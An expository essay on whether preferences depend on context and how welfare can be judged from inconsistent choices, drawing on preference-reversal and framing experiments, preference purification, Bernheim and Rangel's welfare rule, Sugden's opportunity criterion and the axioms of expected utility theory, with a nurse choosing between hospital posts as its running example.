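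Sen argued that we can't tell whether a set of choices is consistent without knowing something beyond the choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, accept this but keep much of the standard theory by adding the norm to it. They list which options the norm forbids on each menu. A person then chooses rationally if she picks something at least as good as every option the norm permits. At the dinner table, the norm forbids taking the last apple. So the woman can prefer an apple to nothing throughout, and both of her choices are rational.

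Context can mislead anyone who infers preferences from choices. An observer who saw only the first menu would wrongly conclude that she would rather have nothing than an apple. On Bossert and Suzumura's account, that choice is no evidence about whether she likes apples, because her manners had already ruled out taking the apple. Similarly, if the nurse leaves the only vacancy to a friend but would have taken one if there had been two, her refusal doesn't show that she no longer wants to be a manager.

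### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Each puzzling choice so far makes sense once we know more about the situation. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports choices that are harder to explain this way. Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets, such as these two.

- Safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
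- Big-prize bet: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

On average, the bets are worth almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. People first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and put a price on each. If both answers came from a single preference, people should have put the higher price on the bet they had chosen, but very often they didn't.

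| Experiment | People | Price they gave | After choosing the safe bet, priced the other higher | After choosing the big-prize bet, priced the other higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Lowest selling price, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | Highest buying price, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | Lowest selling price, real bets | 56% | 11% |

In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students reversed their preference every time they had chosen a safe bet. The students had rated the strength of each preference on a four-point scale, and the ratings were as high for the choices they later contradicted as for the others, so they weren't just indifferent between the bets.

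Carelessness doesn't explain the pattern either. Suppose that a proportion *p* of people's true preferences favour the safe bet, that these preferences are the same in both tasks, and that people sometimes make mistakes when choosing between bets or pricing them. The product *p* × (1 − *p*) can't be more than 0.25, but it would have to be 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270 to fit the three experiments, so no value of *p* fits any of them.

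In the third experiment, which was small but careful, students played with a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. They made every choice and set every price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the final round. Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of an interview with one student shows that he chose the safe bet all three times, but priced it at 400 points each time and the other bet at 500, 650 and 550. His choices were consistent and his prices fairly consistent, but his prices contradicted his choices.

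Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. Choosing between two bets offers no such starting point, so the prize has less influence. Their second experiment supports this. The difference between the possible losses correlated strongly with people's choices (0.82) but had no effect on the prices they set. The ratio of the prizes correlated with the prices they set (0.55) but not with their choices (−0.03).

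Economists had good reason to be suspicious, since most of these students had nothing at stake. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) varied the method in several ways, and the reversals persisted. Real money even seemed to make them more common, though later work has questioned the measure behind that finding. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) studied the effects of incentives, repetition and feedback, both in markets and outside them. According to Collins and James (2015), they made reversals less frequent. Collins and James themselves explain reversals by how the experimenter asks, combined with some randomness in how people choose.

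### Two hundred saved or four hundred dead

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people. Some chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Others were given the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

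The two versions describe the same programmes, but Gaines (2025) reports in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* that about 70% of people chose the certain outcome over the gamble when they read about lives saved, and only about 20% did when they read about deaths. Each person read only one version, assigned at random. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the people would have chosen differently had they read the other version.

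The psychologist David Mandel suggested that the effect arises because people take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200. If so, people who answer the two versions differently are being sensible, because "at least 200 saved" is better news than "at least 400 dead". But Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *"Exactly"*, reran the problem with precise wording and found that the effect survived.

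The largest test of the effect was in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein and colleagues, 2014), which repeated 13 psychological findings in 36 samples with 6,344 participants in total. The effect was one of ten findings that replicated, though it was clearly smaller than in 1981.

Gaines then tried it on 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020, with COVID as the disease and the respondent in charge of policy for their state. He expected people to think harder about a problem they were living through. The gap between the two versions shrank to about 5 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. But the rest of the evidence is against the idea that framing affects only answers people don't care about. Most other replications from the same year found effects at least as large as Klein and colleagues had. According to FORRT, a project that catalogues replications, one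 of them found the effect with both real and hypothetical diseases. Among Gaines's respondents, those who knew someone who had died of COVID showed a gap of about 20 points, though there were too few of them to be sure of it. His wording may also have narrowed the overall gap, because saying that the first option would save "200 of those 600 people" makes it easier to notice the other 400.

### A model of what motivates a person in each context

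The standard theory of choice begins with a ranking of options. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, begin one step earlier, with how the person sees the options. Someone buying yoghurt may care whether it is low-fat and what flavour it is, but not whether the label has an even number of letters. So Dietrich and List explain a person's choices with two things:

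1. A *motivational salience function*, which specifies, for each context, the properties that motivate the person there.
2. A *fundamental preference relation*, which ranks bundles of properties and is the same in every context.

P(x, K) is the set of properties that option x has in context K, and M(K) is the set of properties that motivate the person in K. She sees x as the set of properties in both, P(x, K) ∩ M(K), and chooses an option whose set she ranks at least as high as that of every other available option.

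Suppose the nurse can have any of three posts, with these properties.

| Post | With patients | Better paid | Free evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | Yes | No | No |
| Day clinic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Management | No | Yes | Yes |

At the end of a shift, a colleague asks her which of the three posts she would take. In that context, patients and free evenings motivate her. The next day she discusses the same posts in the personnel office, with the pay scales on the desk, and there pay and free evenings motivate her.

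| Post | What she sees after the shift | What she sees in the personnel office |
|---|---|---|
| Ward | Patients | None of the motivating properties |
| Day clinic | Patients, free evenings | Free evenings |
| Management | Free evenings | Pay, free evenings |
| **Her choice** | **Day clinic** | **Management** |

Her fundamental preferences are the same both times. She prefers patients with free evenings to either alone, and pay with free evenings to free evenings alone. But neither choice required her to compare patients with free evenings to pay with free evenings. So even a complete record of her choices in both places wouldn't show which post she would take if patients and pay both motivated her at once.

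Dietrich and List use the term *context-variance* for cases where what motivates a person varies with the context. They distinguish it from *context-relatedness*, where a person cares about the context itself or about how an option relates to it. For example, the same two properties motivate a woman at every dinner: whether a fruit is an apple and whether it is the last one. She prefers an apple to nothing if more are left, but would rather have nothing than take the last one. Dietrich and List's own character William shows both context-variance and context-relatedness. He politely takes a small apple instead of the last banana, which is bigger, until someone adds a chocolate-covered pear to the basket. The smell makes him forget his manners, and he takes the banana.

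They suggest that context-relatedness often goes with sophisticated choices, such as following a norm, and context-variance with lapses like William's. The betting experiments look like context-variance if people give more weight to the chances when they choose and to the prize when they name a price. The model can handle framing by treating "80% fat-free" and "20% fat" as different properties, even though exactly the same foods have both. "200 saved" and "400 dead" could be different properties in the same way.

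This model could explain any choice if we were free to invent a new property for every option in every context. Bossert and Suzumura's approach has the same weakness, since we could suppose that a norm forbids whatever the person didn't choose. Dietrich and List therefore require the modeller to list the possible properties, and allow motivation to differ between two contexts only if some listed feature of the contexts differs too. In the nurse's case, that feature is the pay scales on the desk. With these limits, some patterns of choice would refute the model.

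The model can predict choices that a ranking of known options can't. If a school offers the nurse a post with sick children and free evenings, her old ranking of three hospital posts doesn't include it. But her preferences about the properties of a post suggest that, if asked after a shift, she will like it about as much as the clinic.

### Stable values, or preferences made on the spot?

All this evidence could mean that people have stable values and that circumstances determine which of them are at stake. That is clearly true of the burning building, the apple and the tea, and it may be true of some of the reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students from their third experiment and urged them to reconsider. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after seeing how the experimenter could use their answers to trade the bets back and forth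 and keep taking points from them. If people correct themselves when they notice a conflict, perhaps they had a preference all along and one of their answers didn't match it.

The other reading is that people often have no preference until somebody asks. Eldar Shafir, Itamar Simonson and Tversky wrote in 1993 that people who face a choice often "seek and construct reasons" to resolve the conflict and justify what they choose. Similarly, one of the betting students said he valued the big-prize bet differently when he saw it alone, "because it wasn't being compared with something". Two students refused to change their answers and insisted that these reflected their true feelings. Even the nine who gave way are weak evidence for stable values, because the experimenter became more and more directive with anyone who resisted, and someone who revises an answer under such pressure may be forming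 a preference rather than remembering one.

Each reading seems right about a different part of what people want. Changing the question changes how people trade one thing against another, such as a better chance against a bigger prize, but nothing in these experiments suggests that they are unsure whether they want more money or fewer deaths. The experimenters also picked options that are nearly equal on a simple calculation, so people's general values gave them little guidance. People probably have fairly stable concerns but often don't settle how much of one they would trade for another until they have to choose. The nurse may have cared about patients, pay and her evenings for years without deciding how much pay would make up for losing her patients.

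If the nurse's values are stable, a file of her stated preferences is incomplete but can be improved. For each entry, the adviser needs to know what else was on offer, how the question was worded, and what the nurse took for granted. "Turned down the only management post because a friend needed it" is more useful than "Turned down a management post", which might mean almost anything. With enough detailed entries, the adviser could work out which properties of a job matter to her, and perhaps correct for the settings in which she answered.

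If the nurse forms some of her preferences only when somebody asks about them, describing the settings in more detail won't reveal what she preferred beforehand, because she didn't have those preferences yet. This also creates a problem for the actual-desire theory, which weighs her desires by their strength. If those strengths depend on how someone asks, the totals do too, and the theory may give no single answer about whether the post is good for her. The adviser is also not a neutral observer in that case, since by discussing salaries she might help create the ambition she then records.

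The adviser can check which situation applies by asking the nurse about the same choice more than once, in different words and places. If the nurse always picks the clinic, the adviser can rely on that answer with some confidence. If she picks the clinic after a shift and management in the personnel office, the adviser should write down both answers and where she gave them, and shouldn't assume the later one is a correction.

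## Can true preferences be recovered from choices that depend on context?

The nurse would choose the day clinic job if asked after a shift, but the management job if asked in the personnel office. An economist who judges how well off people are by whether they get what they would choose therefore gets conflicting answers about which job is better for her. Welfare economists have usually avoided this problem by assuming that people's preferences are stable and don't depend on context.

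*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) illustrates the problem with an experiment on coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others were given a mug and then said whether they would sell it for each of those sums. Every student would go home with either a mug or money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Already having the mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

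Sometimes it is obvious which choice is wrong. When energy tariffs are complicated, people often fail to pick the cheapest supplier of an identical product, though they surely want to pay less. But these tariffs can be ranked by price, whatever anyone thinks of them, and there is no similar way to rank mugs against money, or clinics against management posts.

### What people would choose without their errors

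Many behavioural economists, who study how real choices depart from the standard theory, treat conflicting choices as errors and try to work out what the person would have chosen without error. Hausman calls this preference purification. The best-known version is in Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's 2008 book *Nudge*, where they aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They think people often make decisions they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Full-information theorists say something similar about a person's good, but economists want to use the idea to measure welfare.

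Sunstein and Thaler's main example is a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. The director has to put something there, and she can't just give customers what they would choose on their own, because that depends on how she arranges the food. So Sunstein and Thaler conclude that she should pick the arrangement that makes customers best off. To do this by the customers' own judgement, she has to know their *latent preferences*, the ones they would reveal if they reasoned perfectly. If these also depended on the arrangement, she couldn't use them to choose one. Sugden (2023) complains that Sunstein and Thaler never justify using latent preferences as the measure of welfare.

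Other economists purify preferences statistically. In 2001 Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker imagined a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered survey questions about risky treatments, but the answers were inconsistent. The doctor fits a model that allows for common distortions, such as giving too much weight to losses, then removes the distortions and acts on the consistent preferences that remain.

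### Finding the mistake

The mistake can be hard to identify. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, people choose between gambles A and B, and then between C and D. The table shows what each gamble pays, depending on which of 100 tickets a person draws.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
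| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, but D to C. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so they seem irrelevant to both choices. On the other tickets, A pays the same as C, and B the same as D. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, therefore implies that anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. But the theory equally allows preferring B to A and D to C.

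Leonard Savage, who helped develop the theory, at first preferred A and D himself. He then set out the tickets as above and asked himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000. He wouldn't, so he switched from D to C and felt he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that Savage had only consulted his inclinations in a third situation and used them to settle the other two. He was entitled to do that, but nothing shows that this was the only correct way to resolve the conflict.

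They make a similar objection to the statistical method. People who choose A and D behave as if they had the probabilities wrong, because the step from 99% to 100% affects them more than the step from 10% to 11%. But the experimenter has told them the probabilities, and they could repeat them correctly if asked, so there is no false belief to correct.

### SuperReasoner in the cafeteria

Infante and colleagues think that economists who purify preferences picture each person as an *inner rational agent* trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, which the shell distorts before they become choices. Psychologists can explain the distortions, but they have no evidence of an inner agent. For example, a customer takes cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. Psychologists can explain this by people's tendency to notice what is in front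 of them, without referring to a hidden ranking of cake and fruit.

Some psychologists distinguish a fast, automatic system in the mind from a slow, reflective one. The reflective system evolved later, apparently to help the automatic system with difficult problems, so we can't assume that it could produce a complete and consistent set of preferences by itself, as the inner agent would have to.

Even perfect reasoning might not give a person consistent preferences. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, an ordinary customer choosing between fruit and cake, and SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. Suppose that these facts, together with everything he cares about, still don't settle which is better for him.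 Like Joe, he feels drawn to whichever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of good reasoning by taking it. His choices can therefore depend on how the food is displayed, just as Joe's do.

If SuperReasoner has to choose arbitrarily, the director can't learn what Joe prefers from that choice, even if a truly rational person would settle on one option and stick to it.

The argument assumes that what SuperReasoner cares about doesn't determine which option to choose. For some customers it would, for instance if they cared a great deal about their health and only a little about cake. So the argument shows only that consistent latent preferences may not exist. That possibility is still a serious problem for purification, because people are most easily swayed by a display when they don't much mind which option they get.

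In his reply, *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) separates three complaints and questions all of them: that purified preferences have no basis in psychology, that there is little evidence of what they are, and that policies should aim to help people choose, not to satisfy such preferences. In their response, *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse behavioural welfare economics as they describe it.

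*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by appeal to structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) rather than procedural rationality (how the person reasons). On this view, consistent preferences are a standard for the person to meet and don't have to exist already in the person's head. This seems a good answer to the complaint about psychology. But as Savage's case shows, consistency alone doesn't determine which of two conflicting choices to give up.

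### Preferences as evidence

Hausman has another reason to purify preferences. He treats them as evidence of well-being rather than what constitutes it. He uses "preference" to mean a person's ranking of two options after considering everything she thinks relevant, which usually includes her own good.

According to Infante and colleagues, Hausman thinks preferences are good evidence of what is good for a person when they are self-interested, well informed and undistorted. The nurse's choice to leave a post to a friend, for example, was not self-interested. Hausman recommends that economists try to remove the influence of distortions such as excessive optimism, inertia, inattention, conformity and addiction before relying on preferences.

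On this view, an economist needs to know only which of the nurse's choices is the better guide to how the nurse's life would go, not which preference is her one true preference. To compare the choices this way, the economist needs some idea of what makes a life go well, apart from the choices themselves. If well-being is partly a matter of mood, for example, the economist could check how the nurse feels after a month in each job.

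In *Behavioral economics and the evidential defense of welfare economics*, Heutel (2024) argues that inconsistent choices cast doubt on using preferences as evidence at all, and that treating preferences as evidence doesn't justify purifying them either. He has a point about purification, because making evidence more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. If two witnesses disagree about the colour of a car, ignoring one makes the testimony consistent but doesn't show which colour the car was.

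### Ranking only where choices agree

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a way to judge welfare from choices without looking for true preferences behind them.

1. Record what the person would choose from each set of options under each *ancillary condition*. This is a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that the economist doesn't count as relevant to welfare, such as where the food is on the counter.
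2. Set aside any choices that there is good reason to distrust.
3. Rank option x above option y if, among the remaining choices, the person never chooses y when x is available.
4. If this ranks neither option above the other, leave the pair unranked.

Suppose we know which posts the nurse and a colleague would choose from every menu, both after a shift and in the personnel office.

| Posts on offer | Colleague, in both places | Nurse, after a shift | Nurse, in the personnel office |
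|---|---|---|---|
| Ward, clinic, management | Clinic | Clinic | Management |
| Ward, clinic | Clinic | Clinic | Clinic |
| Clinic, management | Clinic | Clinic | Management |
| Ward, management | Ward | Ward | Management |

The colleague never takes another post when the clinic is available, and never takes management when the ward is available, so the clinic ranks first for her, the ward second and management third. The nurse never takes the ward when she could have the clinic, so the clinic ranks above the ward for her too. But she sometimes takes management over each of the other posts and sometimes doesn't, so management has no rank relative to either of them. Her adviser can tell her to leave the ward if she can get a post at the clinic, but can't tell her whether to accept the promotion to management.

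The rule never ranks options in a circle, even when a person's choices form one. Suppose a third nurse picks the clinic over the ward, the ward over management, and management over the clinic, but picks the clinic when all three are available. The rule ranks the clinic above the ward and the ward above management. It leaves management and the clinic unranked, because she has chosen each when the other was available. A full circle is impossible because she has to choose something from the full menu, and she could not if every post ranked below another.

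Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other ranking can order more pairs of options than theirs without overruling some of the choices that count. If a ranking puts x above y, but the person sometimes chooses y when x is available, the ranking implies that she chose the worse option on those occasions.

Bernheim and Rangel's approach may leave many pairs of options unranked. If a person valued a mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling, an economist could conclude only that it is worth between those amounts to her. Including choices made under more conditions can only remove rankings. They accept that if an economist counted every conceivable situation, choices might conflict so often that they would be nearly useless as a guide.

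There are several ways to get more rankings by dropping some of a person's choices. One is to follow what she usually does and ignore the exceptions. But an economist can always describe more versions of a situation, so it isn't clear how to count them, and people may think most clearly in a rare situation. Another is to ask her which of her choices to respect. But her answer is another choice made in a particular context. If a nurse answers in the personnel office, we will wonder whether she would say the same after a shift.

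### What counts as part of the option?

What we can learn from the nurse's choices depends on how the economist separates options from conditions. If "management, chosen in the personnel office" and "management, chosen after a shift" were different options, her choices would never conflict, but nobody else could use them to decide what to choose for her. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else made the decision. A red car is still red if a planner picks it for you, so its colour is part of the option, but the time at which *you* choose is no longer part of the decision, so it is a condition.

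The woman who won't take the last apple likes apples but thinks taking the last one is rude. She sometimes takes nothing when she could have an apple, so the rule doesn't rank an apple above nothing. Yet she would probably be glad if her host put the last apple on her plate, since she could then have it without being rude. Someone who knew about her manners could work this out, but not from her choices alone.

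### Mistakes about means

Bernheim revised the approach in 2016 and no longer held all his earlier views. He now thought people form preferences only when they have to choose or answer a question. Until then, for example, he might be worried about money, pleased with his work and irritated by a mosquito bite, without having any overall sense of how well off he is.

This makes it hard to say what a mistake is. Economists often define it as a choice that conflicts with true preferences, and then infer true preferences from the choices that aren't mistakes, which is circular. Bernheim avoids the circle by distinguishing *direct judgements*, about things people want for their own sake, from *indirect judgements*, about how to get them. His character Norma can have a red box containing apples or a yellow box containing pears. She likes bananas most, then apples, then pears, and she picks the yellow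 box because she wrongly remembers that it contains bananas. She is mistaken only in her indirect judgement about which box will get her the fruit she prefers.

He defines a mistake as a choice where the person misunderstood her options in a way that conflicts with information available to her, and would have chosen another option if she had understood. The second condition matters because people can make the right choice for the wrong reason. If Norma liked pears more than apples, the yellow box would still have been the right one.

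Under this definition, the adviser can't tell from the nurse's choices alone whether either was a mistake, and has to ask what she believed. If she had forgotten what managers earn until she saw the pay scales on the desk, her choice of the clinic after a shift may have been a mistake, and the adviser could set it aside. If she knew the figures all along and the pay scales only drew her attention to them, neither choice was a mistake, and the two posts stay unranked.

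Bernheim doesn't allow economists to correct people's direct judgements. Some economists treat people's long-term plans as their true preferences and their eagerness for immediate rewards as a bias. Bernheim answers that people rarely wish on their deathbeds that they had spent more time at the office, so perhaps those who plan too much are making the mistake.

He does allow evidence other than choices, such as reports of happiness, but mainly to predict what people would choose if they understood their options. One reason for this limit is that people may change how they use a happiness scale. People who have had a colostomy report being about as happy as everyone else, but many would pay large sums to reverse it. This is a fair reason for caution about surveys, but it counts against them only if we already think willingness to pay is better evidence than reported happiness.

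The revised approach also doesn't resolve the objection that people's wants can shrink to fit their circumstances. A woman who has learned to want very little may understand her options perfectly and choose the same way in every context. Her choices would produce a clear ranking, but that wouldn't show that she has chosen what is good for her.

### Starting from desires instead

In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2021) agrees with much of Sugden's criticism but thinks Bernheim and Rangel's approach survives it. Economists who appeal to latent preferences face a dilemma. If these preferences are supposed to be real states of mind, people act against their own better judgement whenever their choices are inconsistent, which is hard to believe of someone who picks A and D. If they are only what a person would want in better circumstances, they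 may not reflect what the person cares about now.

Thoma proposes starting from people's desires about features of their options, such as that a snack be healthy, cheap or tasty. People form preferences between whole snacks by weighing these desires. If they misunderstand the options, the resulting preference can be mistaken by their own standards. For example, a vegetarian with a sweet tooth might avoid mince pies because he wrongly thinks they contain meat. In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma adds that the mental states that best explain choices are often evaluations of particular aspects of the options, not total rankings.

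This also explains why it makes sense to leave some pairs of options unranked. The nurse's desires about patients, pay and free evenings may be too imprecise to settle whether the clinic or management is better for her. Or they may settle it, but nobody has enough evidence to know the answer. Either way, Thoma thinks that anyone who wants to respect the nurse's judgement should leave the question open and call a choice a mistake only on strong evidence.

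This seems the most convincing defence of the rule, but consistent choices are weaker evidence than it implies. A customer might always take cake over fruit because every cafeteria he visits puts the cake in front. We would need to see him choose in very different places before concluding that he wants cake more than fruit. Thoma also worries that correcting people's choice of means is still paternalistic. If we respect people's views about what to aim for even when those views are wrong, we need a reason not to respect their views about how to achieve it.

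### Valuing opportunity

Sugden judges how well off a person is by the options open to her, instead of ranking those options by how well they satisfy her preferences. On his *opportunity criterion*, which he proposed in 2004 and developed in his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, a person is better off when she keeps all the options she had and gains new ones. If a hospital lets a nurse apply for management while keeping her place on the ward, she has more opportunity, whatever she then chooses and however often she changes her mind.

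He thinks economists should address their advice to citizens, not to a planner who looks after them. Each citizen can ask whether an arrangement is in her own interest, and people who know that their choices depend on context may still want others to respect those choices. The cafeteria director would then not need to find out whether Joe really prefers cake, because she could offer both options and let him decide.

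Whoever arranges the food still has to put something at the front, but Sugden's criterion doesn't favour either arrangement because both offer the same food. It also doesn't rank swapping one option for another, as when a hospital closes a nurse's ward and offers her the clinic instead. Bernheim and Rangel's rule does rank these posts, because she never takes the ward when she could have the clinic. Thoma points out that Sugden's criterion leaves gaps too, so it isn't clearly more helpful than theirs.

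More options can also make a person worse off. Bernheim describes a man on a diet who enjoys his lunch less when he has to turn down tempting food. Adding cake to the menu gives him more opportunity but makes his lunch worse. Sugden can reply that the man might still object to anyone else deciding to remove the cake. That objection is about who should decide. It may be a good reason to leave the cake on the menu, but it doesn't show that having it there is good for him. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) also answers Sugden's criticisms and sets out limitations of the opportunity approach.

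Infante and colleagues also make a more modest proposal for people who must decide on someone else's behalf, like the doctor with the unconscious patient. The doctor can resolve the inconsistencies in the patient's answers to build a usable model, without claiming to have found what the patient really prefers. Infante and colleagues compare this to mapping unemployment, which requires one address for each job seeker even though some have two homes and some have none. The mapmaker has to choose an address for these people, but nobody thinks the choice reveals where they truly live.

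### What the adviser would have to ask

Sugden's criterion requires the least knowledge about the nurse. The adviser needs to know which posts are open to her, and nothing about her mind. But then the adviser can't tell her whether the promotion would be good for her, which is what she came to ask.

To apply Bernheim and Rangel's rule, the adviser needs to know what she would choose from a great many menus, including some that no hospital will ever offer her. The adviser would have to predict most of these choices from what she says or from how similar people choose. Besides her choices, the adviser has to know what she understood about each post and which of its features matter to her for their own sake. For example, if she cares about being *asked* to manage, and not just about managing, a promotion she has to apply for is a different option from one that somebody offers her.

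To apply Hausman's view, the adviser has to ask whether the nurse was choosing for her own benefit, and needs some account of what benefits her. Purification demands the most, because the adviser needs to know how the nurse would choose without errors, and so needs a theory of which influences on her are errors. The pay scales on the desk might distort her judgement by making her think about money, but fondness for her patients at the end of a shift might distort it just as much by making her forget her rent.

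## Can principles of rational choice be universal if nothing has intrinsic value?

An adviser who worries that the nurse's choices conflict assumes that a person's preferences ought to fit together. Many philosophers think this is true of everyone, including some who deny that anything has intrinsic value in the stronger sense, meaning value that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. Others think it is contradictory to hold both views, because a rule that binds everyone wouldn't depend on anyone's attitudes either.

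### Five principles and a theorem

The first principle, which philosophers call the instrumental principle, is that people should take the means to their ends. If the nurse is set on becoming a manager and knows she must pass an exam to become one, she should sit the exam.

The other four principles come from decision theory, which *Decision Theory* (Bradley, 2014) describes as the study of how people choose and how they should. These principles apply to guaranteed outcomes and to lotteries, which are gambles with known chances. Below, A ≽ B means that a person ranks A at least as high as B, A ≻ B means that she prefers A to B, and A ~ B means that she is indifferent between them. The expression pA + (1 − p)C is a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

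1. *Completeness*: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
2. *Transitivity*: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
3. *Independence*: for any C and any chance p above zero, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Adding the same chance of a third thing to both sides changes nothing.
4. *Continuity*: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then for some p between 0 and 1, pA + (1 − p)C ~ B.

Morris and Ripstein, in *Practical Reason and Preference*, explain that completeness makes all of a person's options comparable, and that transitivity ensures that at least one is best. None of the four principles is beyond dispute. Someone who can't rank two very different careers has made no obvious mistake, and people who choose A and D in Allais's problem violate independence. Continuity implies that if you prefer finding a coin to finding nothing, and finding nothing to dying, then some tiny risk of death would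 be worth taking for the coin. That sounds wrong, although people do take such a risk when they cross a road to pick up a coin.

In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy these four principles exactly when some utility function represents them by *expected utility*. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its prizes' utilities, each multiplied by the chance of winning that prize. The person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

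The proof is easiest to follow if there is a best outcome, with utility 1, and a worst, with utility 0. By continuity, the person is indifferent between any outcome in the middle and some gamble between the best and the worst. The middle outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. Suppose one such outcome has utility 0.7, and take a lottery with a quarter chance of the best outcome, a half chance of this middle one and a quarter chance of the worst. By independence, she is indifferent to swapping the middle prize for its matching gamble. The lottery then amounts to a 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.6 chance of the best outcome, and 0.6 is also its expected utility. Every lottery reduces to a single chance of the best outcome in the same way, and she prefers a larger chance to a smaller one.

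The theorem shows neither that people ought to satisfy the four principles nor what they ought to want. Suppose Mira wants as few patients as possible to catch an infection, and Viktor wants as many as possible. Her utility is minus the number infected, and his is the number infected.

| Option | Mira's expected utility | Viktor's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 40 infected for certain | −40 | 40 |
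| Coin toss between none and 100 infected | −50 | 50 |

Mira takes the first option and Viktor takes the second, and both satisfy all four principles. If someone's preferences satisfy the principles, reversing every one of them produces preferences that satisfy the principles too. So no argument from these principles alone could show that Viktor wants the wrong thing.

David Hume wrote in the eighteenth century that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of ...". *Moderate Humeanism* is the modern name for the view that no preference is irrational by itself, but that rationality requires a person's preferences to be consistent with one another. If moderate Humeans are right, principles of rational choice can apply equally to Mira and Viktor without implying that either person's preferences are better.

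### Maurice's holidays

The usual argument for transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might start with C and pay a dollar to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. She would then have C again and three dollars less.

*The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (Hubin 2001) describes a man who does something similar without being irrational. Arnold is at a spa where each room costs a dollar to enter. He pays for the Jacuzzi, then the sauna, then the swimming pool, and then the Jacuzzi again. He has paid to go in a circle, but he wanted some time in each room. So to tell whether people's preferences are circular, we have to know what they think they are getting as well as what they do.

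The philosopher John Broome showed how much depends on this with a traveller called Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. But if the choice is between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering. His preferences seem to run in a circle. Maurice answers that staying at home is not the same outcome in both cases, because if he turns down the mountains to stay at home he looks like a coward, and if he turns down Rome he doesn't. If we count these as two outcomes, his ranking is consistent:

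home (having turned down Rome) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (having turned down mountaineering)

This seems fair to Maurice, and it resembles what economists say about the woman who won't take the last apple. But the same method would excuse anyone, and Broome asked, "Where will it all end?" If we describe every outcome by what the person turned down to get it, Maurice's three options become six outcomes, and no outcome appears in more than one of his three choices. Transitivity only constrains choices that share an outcome, so it no longer rules anything out.

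Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out two remedies that Broome considered. The first counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second lets people distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, but requires them to be indifferent between two outcomes when nothing about the outcomes justifies a preference. Both remedies imply that reason sometimes rules out a preference, however well it fits with the person's other preferences, and moderate Humeans deny this. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, therefore concluded that moderate Humeans must either give up Humeanism or accept that people may have any pattern of preferences among the options they actually face.

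James Dreier replied in 1996 that we can ask Maurice what he cares about. If he cares about not backing out of a climb, the finer description is correct. If he hadn't noticed that his preferences form a circle, they are irrational. Dreier's test is whether Maurice would rather stay at home, having turned down Rome, than go mountaineering. Nobody could offer him that choice, but he can imagine it.

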